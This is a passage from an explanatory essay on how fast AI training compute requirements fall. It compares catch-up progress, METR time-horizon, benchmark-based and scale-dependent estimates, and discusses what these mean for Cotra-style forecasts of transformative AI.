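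Despite these differences, their forecasts were close. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 in September 2025. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, though he thought the index would overstate what he meant by catch-up progress. Checking the forecasts requires a compute figure for whichever model now reaches that level with the least training compute, and its score on the same version of the index.

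Scher chose to include distilled models because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Including them makes sense for a government worried about how soon many groups could copy a dangerous capability. But the resulting rate probably overstates how fast compute requirements are falling for the first transformative model, as does any rate that includes gains from distillation.

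### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

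METR's time-horizon tasks are closer to useful work than predicting text or answering test questions. The model has to carry out a series of steps and correct its own mistakes, and employers already pay for hours of skilled labour. METR also tests finished models, so the time horizon includes gains from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. However, most of the tasks are in software, and progress on them may not match progress in other work.

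Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used time horizons to estimate algorithmic progress. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods A. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by one per cent. Then

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

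and therefore

growth of A = (growth of horizon ÷ ε) − growth of C

Each growth rate here is the yearly change in a natural logarithm.

In round numbers, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Whitfill and his colleagues estimated ε at about 0.454. Dividing the growth rate by ε gives 2.62, so effective compute must have grown e^2.62, or nearly 14-fold, a year. If developers' training compute grew 4-fold a year, better methods account for the remaining factor of 3.4. Using their own data, the researchers estimated a continuous growth rate of 1.265 for A, or about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

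The weakest input is ε. As with k, estimating it requires models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. The researchers used two families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, but horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text. The fit improved when the researchers corrected for this.

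Neither family consists of models trained to reason at length, as the leading models now are. If extra compute lengthens the horizons of reasoning models more than it did for these older ones, ε is too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution in applying their result more widely, because they estimated ε from these two families alone.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a formula for converting capability scores into time horizons, which can be used to test how much ε matters. In this formula, one extra unit of capability adds 3.69 to the logarithm of the horizon. Multiplying 3.69 by the average k of 0.168 gives an ε of 0.62. The Llama 3.1 value of k gives 0.44, very close to what Whitfill and his colleagues found. So the time-horizon estimate uses a slope close to the Llama 3.1 value, which the benchmark researchers trusted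 least.

The horizon's growth rate matters even more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the doubling time at four to seven months. The table shows the effect of both choices, assuming training compute grows 4-fold a year.

| Horizon doubles every | ε | Growth in effective compute per year | Fall in compute requirement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.454 | 14-fold | 3.4-fold |
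| 7 months | 0.62 | 7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 4 months | 0.454 | 98-fold | 24-fold |
| 4 months | 0.62 | 29-fold | 7-fold |

The result of 3.5-fold a year closely matches the rate for text prediction, as Whitfill and his colleagues point out. But the match depends on using the slower horizon trend and the lower ε. With the faster trend, the same method gives rates closer to the benchmark scale's 6-fold or Scher's 16-fold, depending on ε.

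### The rates side by side

The halving times in the table come from the annual factors, except for text prediction, where the annual factor comes from the halving time. "In part" means that the capability scores reflect post-training but most of the compute figures exclude it.

| Measure | Models from | Fall per year | Halving time | Interval for the yearly fall | Includes post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
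| Text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | No |
| METR time horizons | 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1.9 to 37 (95%) | In part |
| 38 benchmarks, most capable models | to 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1 to 50 (range across families) | In part |
| 38 benchmarks, best methods | to 2025 | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 3 to 40 (range) | In part |
| Catch-up progress, median | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3.0 months | none given | In part |
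| Catch-up progress, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 2.1 months | none given | In part |
| Ho's overall judgement, 2026 | recent models | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2 to 50 (80%) | Yes |

These estimates are not fully independent, because several use Epoch AI's compute figures and two rely on the Llama 3.1 family. The faster rates come from newer models, so some of the spread may reflect a real acceleration, but this is hard to tell because the newer studies also measured capability differently. When Ho and his colleagues split their text-prediction data at the start of 2017, progress seemed much faster after that date than before, but splitting the data at other years showed little difference in pace.

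Counting the gains from post-training but not the compute it used makes methods look more efficient than they are. Scher believes the omitted compute was under 10 per cent of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models he used, which would make little difference, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. There is no good estimate of the yearly gain from post-training alone. Epoch AI lists a 2023 study in which individual techniques usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and a 2025 analysis that found a roughly 10-fold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. Anthropic has used 3-fold a year but calls the figure informal and doesn't explain it.

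Ho's judgement of 10-fold a year is therefore partly a guess. He finds some support in comparisons of individual models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing it with other GPT models that don't reason at length suggests that compute requirements fall 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

### Falling prices for running models

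The price of using a model of a given capability has also fallen quickly, and people sometimes cite this as evidence of the same trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress with similar halving times: the eight months from text prediction, six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 4-fold a year, and seven and a half months from the prices of running models. Gundlach and his colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The fall was about 3-fold a year after they restricted the data to open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

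That figure describes computation during use, which can change differently from training compute. A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by giving it fewer parameters and training it on much more text, but training may then take as much compute as before or more. A developer can also save on training and rely on long reasoning, which increases computation during use, as in the comparison of the two Qwen models. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Prices per token are even harder to interpret because they don't account for how many tokens a model needs for a task. Epoch AI found that these prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of capability.

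A forecaster could use the price trend to estimate what it would cost to run a trained transformative model, but not to estimate h in the formula for the training requirement.

### Newer evidence and missing compute figures

Recent papers mostly reuse the estimates above. The range of 3-fold to 60-fold in *The Closing Window* comes from the text-prediction study, Ho's essay and Scher's post. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no new estimate of training efficiency after Ho's February 2026 essay. Tadepalli also takes his rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies, which he says disagree by an order of magnitude. He uses it to model whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute or more researchers. Uncertainty about that rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

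Some newer evidence points to slower progress. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a score near the top of what models had achieved, then checked whether later models kept to the same limit. Later models did so on four of the six benchmarks, with an error below 2 per cent. The limit rose consistently only in mathematical reasoning. If compute requirements were falling several-fold a year on all six benchmarks, later models should have exceeded the old limits. The result is less surprising if scores on some benchmarks were already levelling off, because extra efficiency would then hardly change them.

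Estimates are hard to improve mainly because developers of closed models usually don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI's list includes capability scores from September 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164), on a rescaled version of the benchmark scale. Without a reliable compute figure, it's impossible to tell from a score whether a model is better because of its methods or because its developer used more compute. The time-horizon method has the same problem, since it subtracts the growth in compute from the growth in effective compute. If compute grew 8-fold in a year but the researcher assumed 4-fold, the estimated fall in the compute requirement would be twice as large as the true one.

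For catch-up progress, the direction of the error depends on which model is missing. Scher thinks OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but he had no good compute figure for it. Including o1 could have lowered the starting point of the line and made progress look slower. If a recent and very efficient model is missing, the line ends too high and progress looks slower than it was. Shah expects that missing closed models usually make the estimates too low.

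Heavier use of reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty, because even a correct figure for pretraining covers only part of the total training compute. Suppose a developer used almost no compute for post-training in one year and as much as for pretraining in the next. A researcher who counted only pretraining would overestimate the efficiency gain between the two years by about a factor of two.

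## Do measured gains hold at much larger training scales?

AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, while Cotra's middle neural-network estimate for a transformative model is 3 × 10^34, which is 17 orders of magnitude more. Her estimates with shorter and longer delays before feedback are about 14 and 21 orders of magnitude above AlexNet. The largest training runs so far used a little over 10^26 FLOP, which covers about half of the 17 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who applies the ImageNet halving time to a transformative model assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at both ends of this range.

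### Gains that depend on the amount of compute

Researchers usually state a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, such as 44-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) instead writes it as a function of compute. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some score and the new method needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale.

Whether f changes with C depends on how fast each method improves with compute. Even a perfect language model couldn't predict every word, so its loss has a floor above zero. After researchers subtract this floor, the remaining loss L usually falls as a power of training compute:

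old method: L = a × C^(−p)

new method: L = b × C^(−q)

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, each method is a straight line with a downward slope of p or q. The horizontal distance between the lines is the logarithm of the gain. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the lines are parallel and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the lines move apart and the gain grows with compute. In the invented example below, the diverging lines have p = 0.06 and q = 0.08, so the gain grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

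| Compute with old method (FLOP) | With new method, parallel lines | With new method, diverging lines | Gain, diverging lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10-fold |
| 10^20 | 10^19 | 10^18 | 100-fold |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^21 | 1,000-fold |
| 10^32 | 10^31 | 10^27 | 100,000-fold |

An experiment at 10^16 FLOP would find a ten-fold gain in both cases, so researchers have to run both methods at several scales to tell the cases apart.

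### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions could explain the 22,000-fold gain that the text-prediction trend implies for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one part of a system, here a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and measure how much worse it gets. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach.

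| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the rule that shapes each unit's output | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

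No single change doubled efficiency, and the gains were smaller in combination. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, rescaling, word-order encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. (These measured gains come from fitted curves. Individual training runs gave 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold, which are still below the predictions.)

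Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component performs worse in a modern network than in the network it was designed for. If so, swapping in the old component alone would exaggerate its replacement's contribution. The product of 21.7 equals 4.4 halvings, compared with 3.0 for the measured gain, so a forecaster who added up published gains one by one could overstate progress by almost half.

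They also took estimates from other studies for innovations they couldn't test well: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including these, the total for small models is about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar result from experiments by Josephson's team on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one of them, FlashAttention, speeds up training without changing the number of operations. The reduction in FLOP was therefore probably smaller than 3.5-fold.

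### LSTMs and Transformers at increasing scale

The missing gain could come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs. To look for such methods, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

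The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies its efficiency advantage by about 2.4. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5 above the floor, which takes more compute to reach. This is the same kind of threshold effect as on ImageNet.

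The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. The small component changes therefore seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale the researchers tested, as does using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other gain that depends on scale, a correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text. Under the Kaplan rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the network about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2, which is known as the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP,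 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

The gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule grows with scale because the older rule wastes more compute in larger training runs. Developers can make this correction only once. A compute requirement calculated with the Chinchilla rule already includes the saving, however large the model.

### Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023. The total gain over an LSTM at that scale is about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the fairest way to divide up the total is by counting halvings of the compute required.

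| Source | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Halvings | Share of halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using the Kaplan rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts designs and small component changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the halvings. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is about 6.5-fold. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain it.

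A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 means that the compute needed halved about every 11 months. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain at 10^16 FLOP could be as low as 20-fold, in which case the compute needed would have halved about every two and a half years. The halving time for the same inventions therefore depends heavily on the size of the training run.

All of this depends on extrapolating far beyond very small experiments. Training a Transformer with 29 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about as much as AlexNet took. The figure for 2023 is almost five orders of magnitude higher.

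Over such a distance, a small change in slope makes a large difference. The researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. When they fixed the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without this restriction, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The narrower range is more useful because the wider one includes curves that don't fit the measured losses. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain.

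Tuning could also affect the slopes. AI researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent and bring it closer to the Transformer's. The study used single-layer LSTMs. Two-layer LSTMs performed worse at every size tested, but those sizes were all small, and anyone planning a run of 10^22 FLOP would test deeper LSTMs before settling on one layer.

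The 6,930-fold total mentioned above comes from an earlier version of the paper and is about twice the current figure. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the researchers work, summarised an earlier version in which the scale-dependent changes accounted for 91 per cent of the gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The size of the total is clearly uncertain, but the change to Transformers remains important in the revised version.

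### One series of models, two rates of progress

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers, one per year, that all use the same modern mixture-of-experts design, so the algorithm doesn't improve. Compute grows about 4.1-fold from each model to the next, in line with the trend among notable models.

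An ordinary Transformer without the mixture of experts would need twice as much compute to match any model in the series, so the gain over this baseline stays at 2-fold and measured progress is zero. An LSTM falls further behind as the models grow, so the gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year. In the table, the first model's 100-fold gain over an LSTM is an illustrative assumption.

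| Year | Training compute, relative to the first model | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1,150-fold | 2-fold |
| 10 | 1.3 million | 13,200-fold | 2-fold |

A developer would need exactly as much compute to match the first model in year ten as in year zero, even though growth of 63 per cent a year makes it look as if this requirement halves every 17 months.

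In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes makes the same argument about the eight-month halving time for text prediction. If Transformers have ten times the advantage over LSTMs at 2025 scale that they had at 2018 scale, the method behind that estimate would show an extra ten-fold improvement between those years even if the algorithms hadn't changed. He calls the halving time mostly an artefact of the method. He guesses that, apart from Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have improved efficiency less than ten-fold since 2018.

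His criticism is persuasive if the LSTM and Transformer exponents hold at large scale, since the text-prediction study assumed that progress saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. It is weaker as a claim about all progress since 2018, because neither his tenfold guess nor the 3,360-fold total includes gains from better data.

### Consequences for a model nobody has trained

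Cotra's formula requires an estimate of how much the compute needed to reach one fixed target falls, starting from 2020 methods. The Transformer dates from 2017, so R(2020) already includes its advantage over LSTMs. Using a halving time measured against LSTMs would count that advantage twice.

A Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule is a better reference for her purpose. Against that baseline, the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation are 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold, or about 9.6-fold together. If those gains arrived over the six years from 2017 to 2023, the compute required halved about every 22 months. Including the full 3-fold estimate for better data would shorten that to about 15 months. Both figures apply to runs of about 10^22 FLOP and exclude any gains made after pretraining.

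A forecaster would still have to extend any such rate to 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The effect of even a slight dependence on scale is easiest to see with the 44-fold gain on ImageNet. Suppose the gain changes with compute as

f(C) = 44 × (C/C₀)^s

where C₀ is AlexNet's training compute and s measures how strongly the gain depends on scale. Nobody has measured s for the ImageNet methods, so the values below are only examples.

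| s | Change in gain per tenfold rise in compute | Gain at 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | up 26% | 2,230-fold | 7.6 months |
| 0.05 | up 12% | 313-fold | 10 months |
| 0 | none | 44-fold | 15 months |
| −0.05 | down 11% | 6-fold | 32 months |
| −0.10 | down 21% | 0.9-fold | none |

A change of 11 or 12 per cent for each tenfold rise in compute would be hard to notice in an experiment covering one or two orders of magnitude. Over 17 orders of magnitude, it makes the difference between a halving time of 10 months and one of 32 months. For Transformers compared with LSTMs, s is about 0.28, far larger than any value in the table.

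The possible errors are asymmetrical. A gain that shrinks with scale can disappear, but it can't raise the compute requirement, because a developer could keep the old method. In the last row, for example, the new method has become slightly worse than AlexNet's, so a developer could use AlexNet's instead. A gain that grows with scale can keep reducing the requirement until training reaches some limit on efficiency.

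Scale dependence also affects which methods researchers discover, because some look useless or even harmful in small experiments. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of reducing the memory a Transformer needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem. It became important as models grew. He roughly estimates that methods that need large amounts of compute account for about 99 per cent of the cumulative historical gain.

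If that is right, some of the best methods for training a transformative model may be impossible to discover with today's compute. Algorithmic progress could also slow if compute grows more slowly. Cotra's model treats algorithmic progress and spending as separate inputs, so slower growth in spending doesn't lengthen the halving time.

Tom Davidson of Forethought disputes how tight this link is. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world can afford fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than independent researchers can afford. This reply partly supports Davidson's point, because it implies that researchers can recognise a good method without a training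 run of the largest size. Neither argument shows whether experiments at 10^26 FLOP would reveal what works at 10^34.

### Optimisers whose advantage shrinks

New optimisers provide the best evidence of gains that decline with scale. Wen and colleagues tested them on models of four sizes and found that the advantage of the best ones over a well-tuned AdamW fell from 1.4-fold at about 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At that size, the advantage no longer led to better answers on ten sets of questions, where the average score was 67.15 with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon. A curve fitted to 16 training runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

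If training text grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of model size, so going from 0.13 to 1.2 billion parameters takes about 85 times as much compute. A fall in the gain from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold over that range implies an s of about −0.05, the value that more than doubled the ImageNet halving time in the table.

The trend reversed when Wen and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and trained it on more text. Muon, Soap and Kron, three optimisers that adjust whole blocks of parameters together, gained a larger advantage over AdamW. The gain therefore depends on both the amount of extra compute and how a developer uses it. These experiments suggest a small gain or none for a very large model trained on relatively little text, and a larger gain for a small model trained on a great deal of text. A single function f(C) can describe the gain only if developers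 always divide compute between model size and training text in the same way.

There are also reasons to doubt that the decline continues. The experiments stop at 1.2 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues call for tests of whether the trend persists in the largest models. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger language model, chose a variant of Muon, presumably because they expected it to help. Muon also had an advantage at up to 15 billion parameters in the image-generator experiments described earlier, but only when measured in training steps.

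Gundlach and colleagues found no clear effect of scale when they compared AdamW with plain gradient descent, so optimisers don't all behave the same way. A forecaster would have to estimate s separately for each important method, but most papers that introduce a method don't report results at enough sizes to do this.

### Predicting large boards from small ones

The evidence so far concerns larger models on the same task, but a transformative model would also have to do harder tasks. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied the difficulty of the task using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect opposite sides of a board. A larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules.

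Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, in which a program learns by playing against itself, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved about 2,800 versions during training and calculated their Elo ratings from games against each other. He set the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards, to zero. For each board size, he then found the best rating any network reached with a given amount of compute.

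On every board, performance stayed near random play until training compute reached a certain level, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. With each step up in board size, it took four times as much compute to improve on random play at all, and seven times as much to reach perfect play. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore took 7^6, or about 118,000, times as much compute as on a 3×3 board.

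When Jones fitted the pattern to the smaller boards alone, it accurately predicted the results on larger ones. The error fell rapidly as he included more board sizes. This is encouraging for forecasters because it shows that small experiments can sometimes predict how much compute a problem needs, even when it needs several orders of magnitude more compute than the experiments.

Jones measured how compute requirements grow with board size under one method, but didn't test whether a better method's gain stays the same on larger boards. That would require repeating the experiment with an older method. If the older method needed eight times as much compute for each row and column added to the board, compared with seven times for the newer one, the newer method's advantage would grow by a factor of 8/7 with each increase. It would be about 2.2 times as large on a 9×9 board as on a 3×3 board,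 and about 8.5 times as large on a 19×19 board.

Forecasters would also have to extrapolate much further than Jones did. His longest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP. If compute continued to rise seven-fold with each board size, reaching 3 × 10^34 FLOP would take about 20 more sizes, while his whole study covered seven. Jones cautions that such smooth results could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Hex boards also form an obvious sequence, each slightly larger than the last. No comparable sequence runs from labelling photographs to doing scientific research, so it isn't clear what scale a forecaster would extrapolate along.

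### When methods and compute are interchangeable

Anyone who uses effective compute assumes that doubling the efficiency of methods has the same effect as doubling training compute. Hernandez and Brown's estimate for the largest AI experiments and the estimates based on METR's time horizons depend on this assumption.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, explains what makes the assumption valid. The paper examines whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep accelerating progress without more researchers or chips. The answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Nobody has measured it directly, but other studies have estimated how capability responds to training compute. On the scale the paper uses, the elasticity is about 6.5.

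They use the same 6.5 for algorithmic efficiency. This is correct if capability depends only on efficiency multiplied by compute. That requires algorithmic progress to be scale-free, meaning that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

If the gain grows with scale, more compute allows more training and also makes the new method more efficient relative to the old one. Suppose this relative efficiency rises as T^s, where T is the new method's training compute. Effective compute is then proportional to T × T^s, or T^(1+s). For Transformers measured against LSTMs, the exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 give an s of 0.39. (The earlier value of 0.28 used the LSTM's compute instead of the Transformer's.) Doubling compute would then multiply effective compute by 2^1.39, or about 2.6.

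A study that varied only compute would attribute all of this improvement to compute. The response to efficiency alone would be 6.5 divided by 1.39, or about 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more unit of capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive (roughly 1 divided by 6.5). Using 4.7 instead would raise that threshold to about 21 per cent. They estimate the actual effect at around 9 per cent, which is below both thresholds, so their conclusion that the feedback isn't yet strong enough would still hold.

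The correction almost disappears when the baseline is an early Transformer, because early and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponent. This baseline seems more suitable for current language models, which are nearly all Transformers. The result may not hold for a future design that improves faster with compute than the Transformer, as the Transformer did compared with the LSTM.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on LSTMs and Transformers conflicts with their assumption. They would like AI companies to publish, among other data, estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Forecasters could use those to estimate s for current methods, at least up to the scale of the companies' largest training runs.

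## What if transformative AI is not a fixed target like a benchmark score?

Hernandez and Brown could calculate a halving time because 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet meant the same thing in 2019 as in 2012. Transformative AI has no such score, and many combinations of abilities might change the world enough to qualify. Which ones would qualify also depends on the economy that adopts them. A critic can therefore object that the compute requirement for transformative AI isn't a single quantity, so it can't have the halving time Cotra's formula requires.

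How much this objection weakens the formula depends on what the critic means. The critic may mean that the level of performance that counts as transformative is fixed but unknown, or that it changes as the world does. The critic may also mean that 2020 methods could not reach that level with any finite amount of compute, in which case the starting requirement, R(2020), doesn't exist.

### If the threshold is unknown but fixed

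The formula survives this version. Uncertainty about the threshold becomes uncertainty about R(2020), which Cotra already spread over many orders of magnitude.

A forecast does not even need a single threshold. *GATE* treats the economy as a large set of tasks and assumes that the share AI can perform rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do 5 per cent of tasks at the start, that the share begins to rise at 10^32 FLOP, and that it reaches 100 per cent at 10^36. AI can then do about half of all tasks at 10^34 FLOP. One forecaster might call that transformative, while another might wait for full automation, which takes 100 times as much compute. If better methods halve the compute required every two years, they alone would take about 13 years to close the gap between the two thresholds.

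The halving time may also depend on the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates for image classifiers were shorter at higher accuracy thresholds, so a forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can't be sure which halving time to use. *GATE* avoids this choice by applying one algorithmic progress multiplier to all tasks, which Epoch AI lists as a limitation of the model.

### If the threshold moves

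Epoch AI also lists the assumption that the set of tasks never changes. In reality, new tasks could appear as AI takes over old ones. The compute requirement would then change for reasons that have nothing to do with training methods, and the formula would need another factor:

R(t) = R(2020) × 2^(−(t−2020)/h) × M(t)

M(t) is the compute needed to reach year t's target divided by the compute needed to reach the 2020 target, using the same methods for both.

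M could fall as the economy adapts to AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, expects narrow systems to prove useful at a few tasks and companies to build them into their work. This would attract money and produce records of people working with AI, which developers would use to train broader systems. Eventually some combination of AIs would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative, without any single "master run" that trains one model to do everything. An economy that has spent 20 years adapting to AI might need a less capable model for the final step than the economy of 2020 would have needed.

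M could also rise. Cotra's proxy is economic growth ten times faster than today's, and a few tasks that only people can do might hold growth below that level. If those are the hardest tasks to automate, a model that would have looked transformative in 2020 might not produce that growth.

Even slow movement matters. The table assumes that better methods halve the requirement every two years.

| Change in the target, with methods held fixed | Halving time of the requirement |
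|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every five years | 17 months |
| No change | 24 months |
| Compute needed doubles every five years | 40 months |
| Compute needed doubles every two years | none, the requirement stays level |

The formula can still be used only if someone can estimate M(t), which no benchmark measures. An estimate would have to come from economics, such as studies of which tasks limit output once companies have automated the rest.

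### If the old methods could never have reached it

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, that a multiplier can't describe the kind of progress that matters most. People can graph the growth of computing power but not the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy answers that Cotra's model already includes algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky replies that developers will take "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", rather than run her imagined method more efficiently. Her estimates concern a network's parameter count and the number of examples it learns from, and the first successful design might not have those properties.

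He tested the idea on past systems. If compute requirements halve every two to three years, he argued, then it should have been possible to match GPT-2 using only pre-2017 methods and about twice its compute. It should also have been possible to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found neither believable. In 2006, researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and making them wider didn't help much. The 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the output of 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to turn much more compute into much better results.

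The GPT-2 example counts against Cotra's rate more than against the idea of a multiplier. LSTMs improve with compute, though more slowly than Transformers. The true ratio at GPT-2's level was therefore probably far above two, but there is no sign that it was infinite.

Go is a better example for Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors*, reprints a discussion of cases like it. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, could match the best modern image classifiers with the same training data and any amount of compute. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps, and that returns diminish steeply beyond it. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be worth only about a tenfold increase in compute. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with more compute after the old one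 has stopped.

Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the chess program that won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computation during play. But he saw no practical way to scale the old algorithms up to the standard of 2015. Chess therefore gives a ratio of about 50 at the 1995 standard and no usable ratio at the higher 2015 standard.

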